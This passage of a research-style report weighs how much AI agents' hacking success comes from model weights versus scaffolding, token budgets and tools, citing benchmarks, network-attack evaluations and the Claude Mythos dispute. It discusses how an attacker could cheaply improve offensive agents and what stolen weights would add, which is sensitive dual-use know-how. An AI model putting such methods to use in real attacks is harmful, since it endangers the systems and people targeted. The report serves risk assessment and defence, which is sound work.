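Better tools gave the largest gain on the puzzles and none on the network, where the agent improved only with planning and memory. The web puzzles usually take one to three steps, while a successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten. In a sample of failed runs from older agents, better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures on the puzzles but only 21% of those on the network. Agents often found a password early on but no longer had it in their context when they needed it.

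The network result rests on differences of one host at a time, and Deng and colleagues added the components in a fixed order, which affects how much credit each receives. Still, the network result fits the ARTEMIS result. A long attack requires storing what the agent has learned and dropping leads that aren't working, and scaffolding can do both.

Specialist scaffolding can also fail outside the conditions it was built for. Anthropic reports that models completed multistage attacks in nine of ten simulated networks with a toolkit called Incalmo, and in none without it. But on the university network, Incalmo with GPT-5 stalled while surveying the target and found nothing. Lin, Jones and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task plan.

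### Plain coding agents on web challenges

Designers of security agents often introduce new scaffolding and a new model together. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two by running three ordinary coding agents on the same 104 XBOW challenges. The agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, have no special machinery for security work. Each ran with GPT-5 and a spending limit of $0.75 per challenge, and attempted the whole set twice. The researchers put a new random flag in every challenge so that the model could not have memorised the answer.

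They then gave Codex two kinds of security prompt, and finally ran it with newer models and its normal prompt:

| Agent and model | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security instructions | 64 | 58 | 68 |
| Codex, GPT-5, security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 |
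| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 |

The choice of scaffolding mattered even among the general agents. Codex solved 12 or 13 more challenges on the first pass than OpenCode and Pi, and both differences were statistically significant. It also cost about 2.3 times as much per pass, because the other two tended to abandon difficult challenges earlier. OpenAI designs Codex around its own models, so the ranking might change with another company's model.

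Both security prompts raised the cost by about a sixth and produced fewer solutions over the two passes. Two passes are too few to prove that the prompts made the agent worse, since Codex with its normal prompt solved 70 challenges in each pass but only 59 in both. Still, the results don't support the idea that security instructions alone make a general agent much more dangerous.

Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems. MAPTA, which divides the work between several agents and checks their exploits, had solved 76.9% with GPT-5. Codex averaged 67.3%, 9.6 points lower. PentestGPT v2 had solved 85% with GPT-5.2, and Codex averaged 79.8%, 5.2 points lower. However, the 85% is the best of Deng and colleagues' three trials. Their average was 83%, about 3 points above Codex's.

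These margins are much smaller than the gain in Deng and colleagues' own experiment, where the complete scaffolding scored 31 points higher than a command shell alone. Codex with the same model already achieves about 26 of those points. The comparison is rough because Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun either specialised system and had to repair about 40 of the challenges before using them. MAPTA was also cheaper, at about $0.21 per challenge compared with $0.27 for Codex. An attacker who could afford a second pass with Codex would solve slightly more challenges than either specialised system did in its published results.

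Newer models added far more. With the same scaffolding and prompt, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 raised Codex's average by 12.5 points, and GPT-5.5 raised it by another 12.5, to 92.3%. The spending limit rose to $5 for GPT-5.5, but that explains only part of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 would still have solved 89 challenges within the original $0.75. It also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2. The challenges are public, so newer models may have seen descriptions of them in training, which random flags don't prevent.

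### What an attacker can change with eight GPU hours

All of these experiments test fixed agents, but an attacker can keep modifying an agent until it succeeds. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The computing cost less than $36. They assumed that the attacker had no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from.

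They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in scaffolding from New York University (NYU). The main test was a set of 36 puzzles from InterCode CTF, which draws on a competition for high-school students. They tried five changes, and only one of them alters the weights:

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt from the beginning | Only the amount of computing |
| Allow more rounds of action in each attempt | A limit in the scaffolding |
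| Have the model rewrite the task prompt after a failure | The scaffolding |
| Have the model redesign the agent's workflow | The scaffolding |
| Train the model on its own successful attempts | The weights |

The original agent solved 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. Rewriting the prompt after each failure gave the best result within the budget, a relative gain of more than 40%, which raised the success rate to a little over 81%. The higher rate counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

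Most of the gain came from having more attempts. After ten attempts, the agent with rewritten prompts had failed on an average of 6.7 of the 36 puzzles, compared with 7.0 for the agent that simply started again each time. The agent with rewritten prompts reached a given success rate in fewer attempts, but its lead was always less than one puzzle.

Training took about seven of the eight hours and used only 33 successful attempts as examples. Wei and colleagues report that a short round of training improved results on new puzzles, while a longer one made the model's attempts too similar. However, their count of failed puzzles rose from 16.2 per run before the short training to 16.8 after it. Redesigning the workflow reduced the count to 13.2. Changing the scaffolding therefore seems to have helped more than changing the weights, although 33 examples are a very weak test of what training can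 do.

The 40% figure applies only to targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. On a live network, failed logins may lock an account or alert a defender, which makes the next attempt harder. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt in such cases. The attacker can still train the model or redesign the workflow beforehand, and can let the agent run for longer, but Wei and colleagues found no further benefit from running it beyond 40 rounds.

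More rounds also did little when the puzzles were too hard for the model. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds increased the average number solved in one attempt from 5.1 to 6.8 on NYU's collection of 200 university-level challenges, and from 17.3 to 20.9 on the 36 easier puzzles.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up, with stronger open-weight models and larger changes to the scaffolding. The weights stay fixed, but the model reviews the record of each failed attempt and edits the agent's strategy, its rules for using commands, the way it filters output and its library of notes. The system keeps several versions of the agent and develops the most promising ones.

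Across four models and four sets of tasks, an agent that could diagnose its failures and edit itself solved a share of tasks that was, on average, 13.6 percentage points higher than the unmodified agent's. Extra attempts can't explain the gain, because both agents had up to 16, and going from 4 to 16 attempts had improved the unmodified agent by only 1.4 points. The self-editing agent did use additional computing for diagnosis and editing, so the comparison isn't fully equal. The method also works only if the agent can try the same target again.

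Better scaffolding sometimes made up for a weaker model. On 33 penetration-testing scenarios, it raised Qwen3-235B's score from 24.3% to 63.6%, slightly above the 60.6% that the stronger Kimi K2.5 achieved without modification. On the NYU challenges, it raised Qwen3-235B's score only from 20.3% to 29.2%, well below the unmodified Kimi K2.5's 39.6%.

### When the model or the scaffolding matters more

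On short, self-contained tasks, the model matters more once the agent has a decent set of tools. Scaffolding matters more when a model can carry out each step of an attack but loses track of the whole, or when it makes routine mistakes that software can correct. *APT-Agent* (2026) gives an example of both problems. Its full agent succeeded in 84% of 70 trials. The success rate fell to 54% without the module that corrects faulty commands and the one that prevents repeated actions.

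Scaffolding of this kind loses value as models improve. Deng and colleagues ran five older security agents on the XBOW challenges. The agents solved 27% to 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the worst agent with GPT-5 did slightly better than the best with GPT-4o. Much of their scaffolding had compensated for short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools, which were smaller problems for GPT-5.

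It is less clear whether the same will happen on networks. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) tested a 630-line harness on GOAD, the five-host network. One part of the harness keeps a long-term plan, and another carries out one task at a time with a fresh context. The harness took over all three of the network's domains (separately administered groups of machines and accounts) in three of five runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and in three of five with Gemini 3 Flash. Opus compromised accounts more than twice as fast but cost about twelve times as much per hour.

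The scaffolding still contributed something. In Happe and Cito's pilot runs, mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines, made a first break-in but didn't progress to a multistage attack. Deng and colleagues had compromised only two of the five hosts with an earlier version of Cochise and the same Gemini model, so better models can't fully explain the newer result. Happe and Cito expect the necessary scaffolding to shrink as models improve. Anthropic has some evidence for this from nine simulated networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on one of them without special tools in two of five trials, but it still needed those tools to make meaningful progress on five of the networks.

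Long attacks on networks therefore provide the best case for treating scaffolding as a source of dangerous capability. The case for keeping scaffolding secret is still weak, because an attacker could use ARTEMIS, Codex or Cochise instead, which are all public. None of these studies measured how much worse those are than a developer's private scaffolding. The live-network study also didn't include an open-weight model, so it can't show how much an attacker would gain in that setting by stealing a private model's weights.

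## The dispute over whether Mythos or its scaffolding found the bugs

A dispute that began in April 2026 supplies some of the missing comparison between a private model and public ones. Anthropic announced that it had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model could also turn such flaws into exploits, or working attacks.

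Stanislav Fort replied within two days, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". Fort founded AISLE, the company that argues for compact models in the right harness. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Anthropic has less reason to restrict Mythos if older models can do most of the same work.

Finding and using a flaw involves four kinds of work. Search is choosing which code to examine, often from tens of thousands of files. Detection is spotting the flaw in that code. Verification is confirming that a suspected flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it. Exploitation is building a working attack. AISLE's evidence is mainly about detection and search, while Anthropic's strongest evidence is about exploitation, so the two companies were often describing different kinds of work.

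Every company in the dispute sells something that its own conclusions favour. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if Mythos seems exceptional. AISLE, which the AI company Cohere acquired in November 2026, sells a bug-finding system that can run on many models. Semgrep, which sells a code-scanning harness, and XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, also ran their own tests. However, AISLE and Semgrep published enough of their April tests for others to check them.

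### How Anthropic ran Mythos

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold, the same design Anthropic's researchers had used with earlier models. Mythos first rated a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of Claude Code running Mythos then examined one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each was essentially asked to find a vulnerability and could run the program to test suspected flaws. A final Mythos agent reviewed each report and filtered out minor problems.

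About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other results. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so a fair comparison would give another model a similar number of attempts.

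### Spotting a flaw in the right code

Fort isolated the functions that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised and showed them to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. That flaw gives an outsider full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, costs $0.11 per million tokens.

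The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how the software compares very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully recovered it. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3-32B classified the code as safe.

A reader then found that GPT-OSS-20B still reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. In response, Fort tested models three times each on the original and repaired versions. Of the six models with a full set of runs, only GPT-OSS-120B was right about the repaired code every time, and three were wrong every time. Those three models' success on the original function is little evidence that they recognized the flaw, since a model that calls every function vulnerable would also have flagged it.

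Fort describes these results as an upper bound on what the models would do unaided, because the prompts supplied the right function and sometimes a hint about the kind of error. Fort defends this help by arguing that good scaffolding would narrow the search in the same way.

Carlini and colleagues have some evidence that weights still matter for finding bugs. They ran each model once on the same 7,000 or so entry points, the places where a tester can feed data into a program, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos caused 595, though many such crashes are useless to an attacker. Simple flaws therefore seem to need no special weights once a model is given the right code, while finding subtler ones still depends on the model.

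### Choosing where to look

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers the step that Fort had skipped. Semgrep tested five models on the same two flaws, first showing them the whole file and then only the function that contained the flaw. It ran each combination eight times with a plain request to find the vulnerability. For four of the models, the number of runs whose main finding was the right flaw, at least in outline, was:

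| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Semgrep's text and score tables disagree about the fifth model, DeepSeek R1, but the model's main finding was never the right one when it had the whole file. Complete answers were rare for every model. None of the 40 whole-file runs on OpenBSD identified all three parts of the flaw. Only four of the 40 single-function runs did, and one of those then called the code safe.

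In Semgrep's test, models almost always failed when they searched a whole file but often succeeded when they searched a single function. But Semgrep didn't test Mythos, and it used a plain prompt and eight runs, whereas Anthropic used about 1,000 runs and agents that could execute the program. The test shows how much a narrow search helps, but it doesn't show that older models would have failed in Anthropic's scaffolding.

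AISLE then built a scanner to narrow the search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a 1,700-line program that sends every file through the same three steps. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. A second call uses the briefing to look for flaws. Further calls review each suspected flaw and search the rest of the code for evidence. The model never chooses which file to read and can't run the code being scanned.

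Using this scanner on the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs and raised no false alarm about it in three runs on the repaired file. With Semgrep's plain prompt, the same model had found it in two of eight runs. The samples are tiny, the two tests were scored differently, and AISLE built the scanner after studying this flaw. Still, this comparison came closest of the April tests to changing only the scaffolding, and the change made a large difference.

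AISLE next used GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's cheapest model, to scan all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner reviewed its own findings. AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. Model fees for this scan, another of OpenBSD and all the related tests came to less than $100, excluding staff time. However, the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

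APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports a similar result from a more elaborate workflow, in which one agent keeps a journal and decides which specialist agent to run next. A researcher ran the workflow with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, reproducing Anthropic's findings and discovering new flaws.

The case for scaffolding is strongest in the search for bugs, because a program can send every file to a cheap model, so an attacker doesn't need a model that can identify which files to check. A stronger model might need fewer attempts, but none of these studies compared Mythos with a public model on the same codebase with the same scaffolding and budget.

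Counts of disclosed vulnerabilities don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so much of the rise could come from extra spending.

### Separating real flaws from false alarms

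A list of several hundred suspected flaws is of little use until someone removes the false ones. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar reran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but repeat scans showed that this was mostly chance. Gemma 4 31B found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20B's finding survived the scanner's review in 11 of 14 repeats.

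False alarms were a more lasting problem. The full scan with Gemma produced 30 findings, and only one was a real defect (a different one from the known flaw). The blogger then added a step in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach, which reduced the findings to 5. In a separate check, the new step kept the known flaw in all five tests. The blogger sells a course on building such systems, but has published the code and results.

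Ordinary software can verify some flaws better than any model. Checking tools usually detect errors in how a program uses memory, so an agent that triggers such an error has good evidence of a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox's developers after testing Opus 4.6 were genuine. The tools often miss errors in a program's logic, so verifying those depends more on the model's judgement.

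Mythos seems to have better judgement than earlier models. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better severity ratings. When professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos's reports, they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

XBOW's results were more mixed. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but also rejected some real flaws because the evidence didn't meet its criteria exactly. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers worked alongside the models. Verification therefore depends on the weights, the scaffolding and often a person. The scaffolding contributes most when an automatic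 test can determine whether a flaw is real.

### One model in three harnesses

Semgrep's later benchmark covers search, detection and verification together for one type of flaw, in which an application fails to check permissions and lets one user open another user's data. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 examples in four codebases. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives each system's recall (the share of the 144 that it found) and precision (the share of its reports that were correct).

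GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, one of which was Semgrep's own product. Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model. But recall also varied by a factor of 5.7 across the models that Semgrep ran with only a standard prompt, from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5. In Semgrep's tests, therefore, the harness and the model had effects of about the same size.

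The factor of 6.5 also depends on how poorly the worst harness performed. The highest recall in a custom harness was 72.2%, nearly double Opus 5's 38.2%. This comparison better indicates how much specialist scaffolding can add for this type of flaw, although the two figures may come from different models.

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, which put it 15th out of 17 on recall. The open-weight GLM 5.2 beat it on recall and precision. This ranking is weak evidence about Mythos's weights, because Semgrep could run the model only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and fixed matching rules to score the others. Semgrep says the choice of scoring method changed the results enough that it is rerunning the tests.

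AISLE has a more striking result on curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. On 24 August 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in the code. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then submitted 29 findings. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

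Since curl's own team judged the findings, AISLE almost certainly found flaws that systems with stronger models had missed. The reason is less clear, because Fort doesn't name the models AISLE used or compare how much computing power each system used. AISLE had also been scanning curl for months, so its staff may have known better where to look.

### Building a working exploit

In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says AISLE matches Mythos at finding and fixing flaws, which is what defenders mostly need, but doesn't claim it matches Mythos at exploiting them. In AISLE's April test, none of the cheap models found Mythos's method for getting around the size limit on the FreeBSD attack. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort didn't test.

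An attacker does need exploits, and here the evidence clearly favours the weights. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, provide the best test, because they changed the model and the harness separately. They used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each model received the developers' repair for the flaw as a clue, and had the same tools and up to 300 turns. A second version of the harness added coaching, such as reminders to submit partial work or to keep going. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. They recorded how many of the 41 flaws each combination took to a given stage in at least one of three attempts:

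| Model and harness | Partial control inside V8's sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Attacker's code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, standard | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, coaching | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coaching | 8 | 0 | 0 |
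| GLM 5.1, standard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the model mattered far more than changing the harness. In the standard harness, Mythos got its own code to run on 18 flaws, while the eight public models did so on none. With Codex, GPT-5.5 reached that stage on one flaw. Coaching helped GPT-5.5 with the first stage but halved Gemini's count. The clearest benefit of Codex was its lower cost, about $10 per attempt compared with $51 in the standard harness.

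Mythos also cost the most, at $204 per attempt, because Lee and Brumley limited turns but not spending. More turns alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the other models' failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. Better scaffolding might have narrowed it, because the test used only general harnesses. But *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the only other model on the leaderboard to get its code running did so on just two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's developers to verify.

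Mythos had a smaller lead on easier targets. *ExploitGym* is a set of 898 known flaws in browsers' V8 engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Its main test turned off standard protections and ran each model in its developer's recommended harness. Mythos produced 157 working exploits, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.6.

XBOW also kept its scaffolding fixed and changed the model. Ziegler reports that XBOW's agents missed 42% fewer website vulnerabilities with Mythos than with Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent proved it could exploit the flaw. GPT-5.5 came closer to Mythos than Opus 4.6 did. Ziegler also found that running a cheaper model for longer was often a better use of the same money.

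XBOW's scaffolding gave agents access to the running website, which no model could replace. Agents in this test did worse without the website than without the source code, even though all the flaws were visible in the code. Without the website, Mythos's results dropped less than the other models' did, which fits Ziegler's view that its greatest strength is reading code.

In spring 2026, an attacker with a public model and free scaffolding could already find many flaws. Stolen Mythos weights would have helped most in building exploits against well-protected software, where none of the open-weight models in Lee and Brumley's test got past the sandbox. An attacker with a GPT-5.5 account would have gained less from the stolen weights on easier targets, if OpenAI's safeguards didn't block the work.

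That advantage was also temporary. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit-building, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

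## What larger computing budgets and specialist tools add

An agent can score higher without better weights or better-designed scaffolding, because it used more tokens or had a tool that somebody else built. In Lee and Brumley's exploit test, an attempt with Mythos cost four times as much as one with GPT-5.5. On the university network, ARTEMIS kept working for hours after Codex had stopped. From comparisons like these, readers can credit the model or the scaffolding with results that extra computing helped to achieve.

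### Why success rises with the logarithm of the budget

A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Long tasks use millions of tokens, partly because the model rereads the growing conversation on every pass through the loop.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested models on hacking puzzles with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

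As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Getting from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 ÷ 4.6, or about 5.4 points:

success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million)

Doubling the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens raises the success rate by 5.4 points, to 10.4%. Doubling it from 25 million to 50 million adds the same amount but takes 25 million extra tokens instead of 2 million. If the pattern continued, a 50% success rate would need about 650 million tokens. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since it gives negative success rates below about 1 million tokens and eventually passes 100%.

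One likely reason for this pattern is that tasks vary enormously in length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions, so each increase in the budget lets agents complete another group of longer tasks. Agents did not solve about 8% of AISI's puzzles until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

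Extra tokens help only if the scaffolding and the model can both use them. AISI's scaffolding summarised old material whenever the context window filled up, so the agent could keep going. The control harness in Lewis's experiment stopped when the window was full, so a larger budget would not have helped it. AISI can't say precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffolding and how much from the model, but newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did in the same type of scaffolding.

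These budgets are cheap for an attacker. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, an AI security company that ran similar tests with AISI, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $10 run succeeds a quarter of the time, each success costs $40 on average. The cost per success usually falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

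### Where extra tokens help

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens outside hacking. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran in one simple ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, and its last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

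| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
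| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Under 0.1 |

The gain from extra tokens on Terminal-Bench looks small only because its usual budget is already close to this study's limit. Each doubling of the budget raised Terminal-Bench scores almost as much as FrontierMath scores, though the FrontierMath result rests on just 12 problems. On SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench, the models came close to the best scores they could reach with this scaffold within the usual budget.

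McFadyen and colleagues also included AISI's earlier tests of ten models on 71 hacking puzzles. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget understate what they could do. There may be a limit at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on other tasks. All four kept improving, but each doubling of the token budget eventually added less than the one before.

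On some tasks, agents gain much more from repeated attempts when they can tell whether they have succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An attacker often gets such feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone investigating a suspicious alert may have no equivalent check. Consistent with this, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench's hacking puzzles but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive work. With only one benchmark on each side, this is weak evidence that cheap computing favours attackers.

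An attacker can also divide a budget among several independent attempts. Splitting a fixed budget into ten attempts raised the chance that at least one succeeded from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Each attempt at a long task needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from the split because they made better use of a single long attempt.

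More tokens can make up for weaker weights only to a limited extent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the newer ones. AISI found a similar pattern on hacking tasks, where raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens widened the gap between newer and older models. It estimated that the larger budget increased the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14 hours of human work. Tests with a small budget can therefore miss much of what new weights add.

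### A simulated network attack with the same token limit

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, shows the contribution of the weights more clearly, because AISI tests models on it with simple scaffolding and the same limit of 100 million tokens per run. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to one part and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

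Most of the results come from two reports, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Weights | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | 16 |
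| Kimi K3 | Due for open release when tested | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Private | 22 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | Private | 28.5 |

Within about five months of Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, the best private models were getting more than 12 steps further than it had with the same number of tokens. AISI didn't design this comparison as a strict ablation, and small changes to its scaffolding between tests could have affected the scores. But simple scaffolding is unlikely to explain most of a gain this large, so the newer weights probably do.

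The first version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten runs each, the difference could be due to chance. However, the later checkpoint also finished an attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which the first version had never done.

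Finishing The Last Ones took both capable model weights and a large token budget. No model that AISI had tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, even for Mythos. Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off well before the token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think the model had reached the edge of its ability.

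These results also compare private models with the best substitute for them, which the university network test did not do. Kimi K3 averaged 11.5 fewer steps than the most capable US models and finished in 1 of 10 runs, while the two most reliable private models finished in 6 and 7. On the 41 browser flaws in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. In mid-2026, then, an attacker with simple scaffolding and plenty of tokens would still have gained a lot from stolen frontier weights.

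Better scaffolding might have narrowed that gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the scores can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Deng and colleagues' experiment suggests that planning and memory tools could help models sustain long plans.

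The Last Ones is easier than most real targets because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planned route to full control. AISI therefore built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planned route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never took it over.

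Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so the result is closer to what a thief could do with the weights than to what an ordinary customer could.

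### Specialist tools in biology and chemistry

A specialist tool is a program, database or instrument that does a job the model does badly or can't do. For example, a model may guess at a DNA sequence, while ordinary software can compare two sequences exactly. The scaffolding connects the model to the tool, but the tool usually comes from someone else. In 2023, researchers connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and automated laboratory equipment in the systems ChemCrow and Coscientist.

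Measuring what specialist tools add requires running the same models with and without them. Two recent studies of novices instead compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, so their results show what AI adds to a web search but can't separate the model's effect from that of specialist tools.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting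 experiments.

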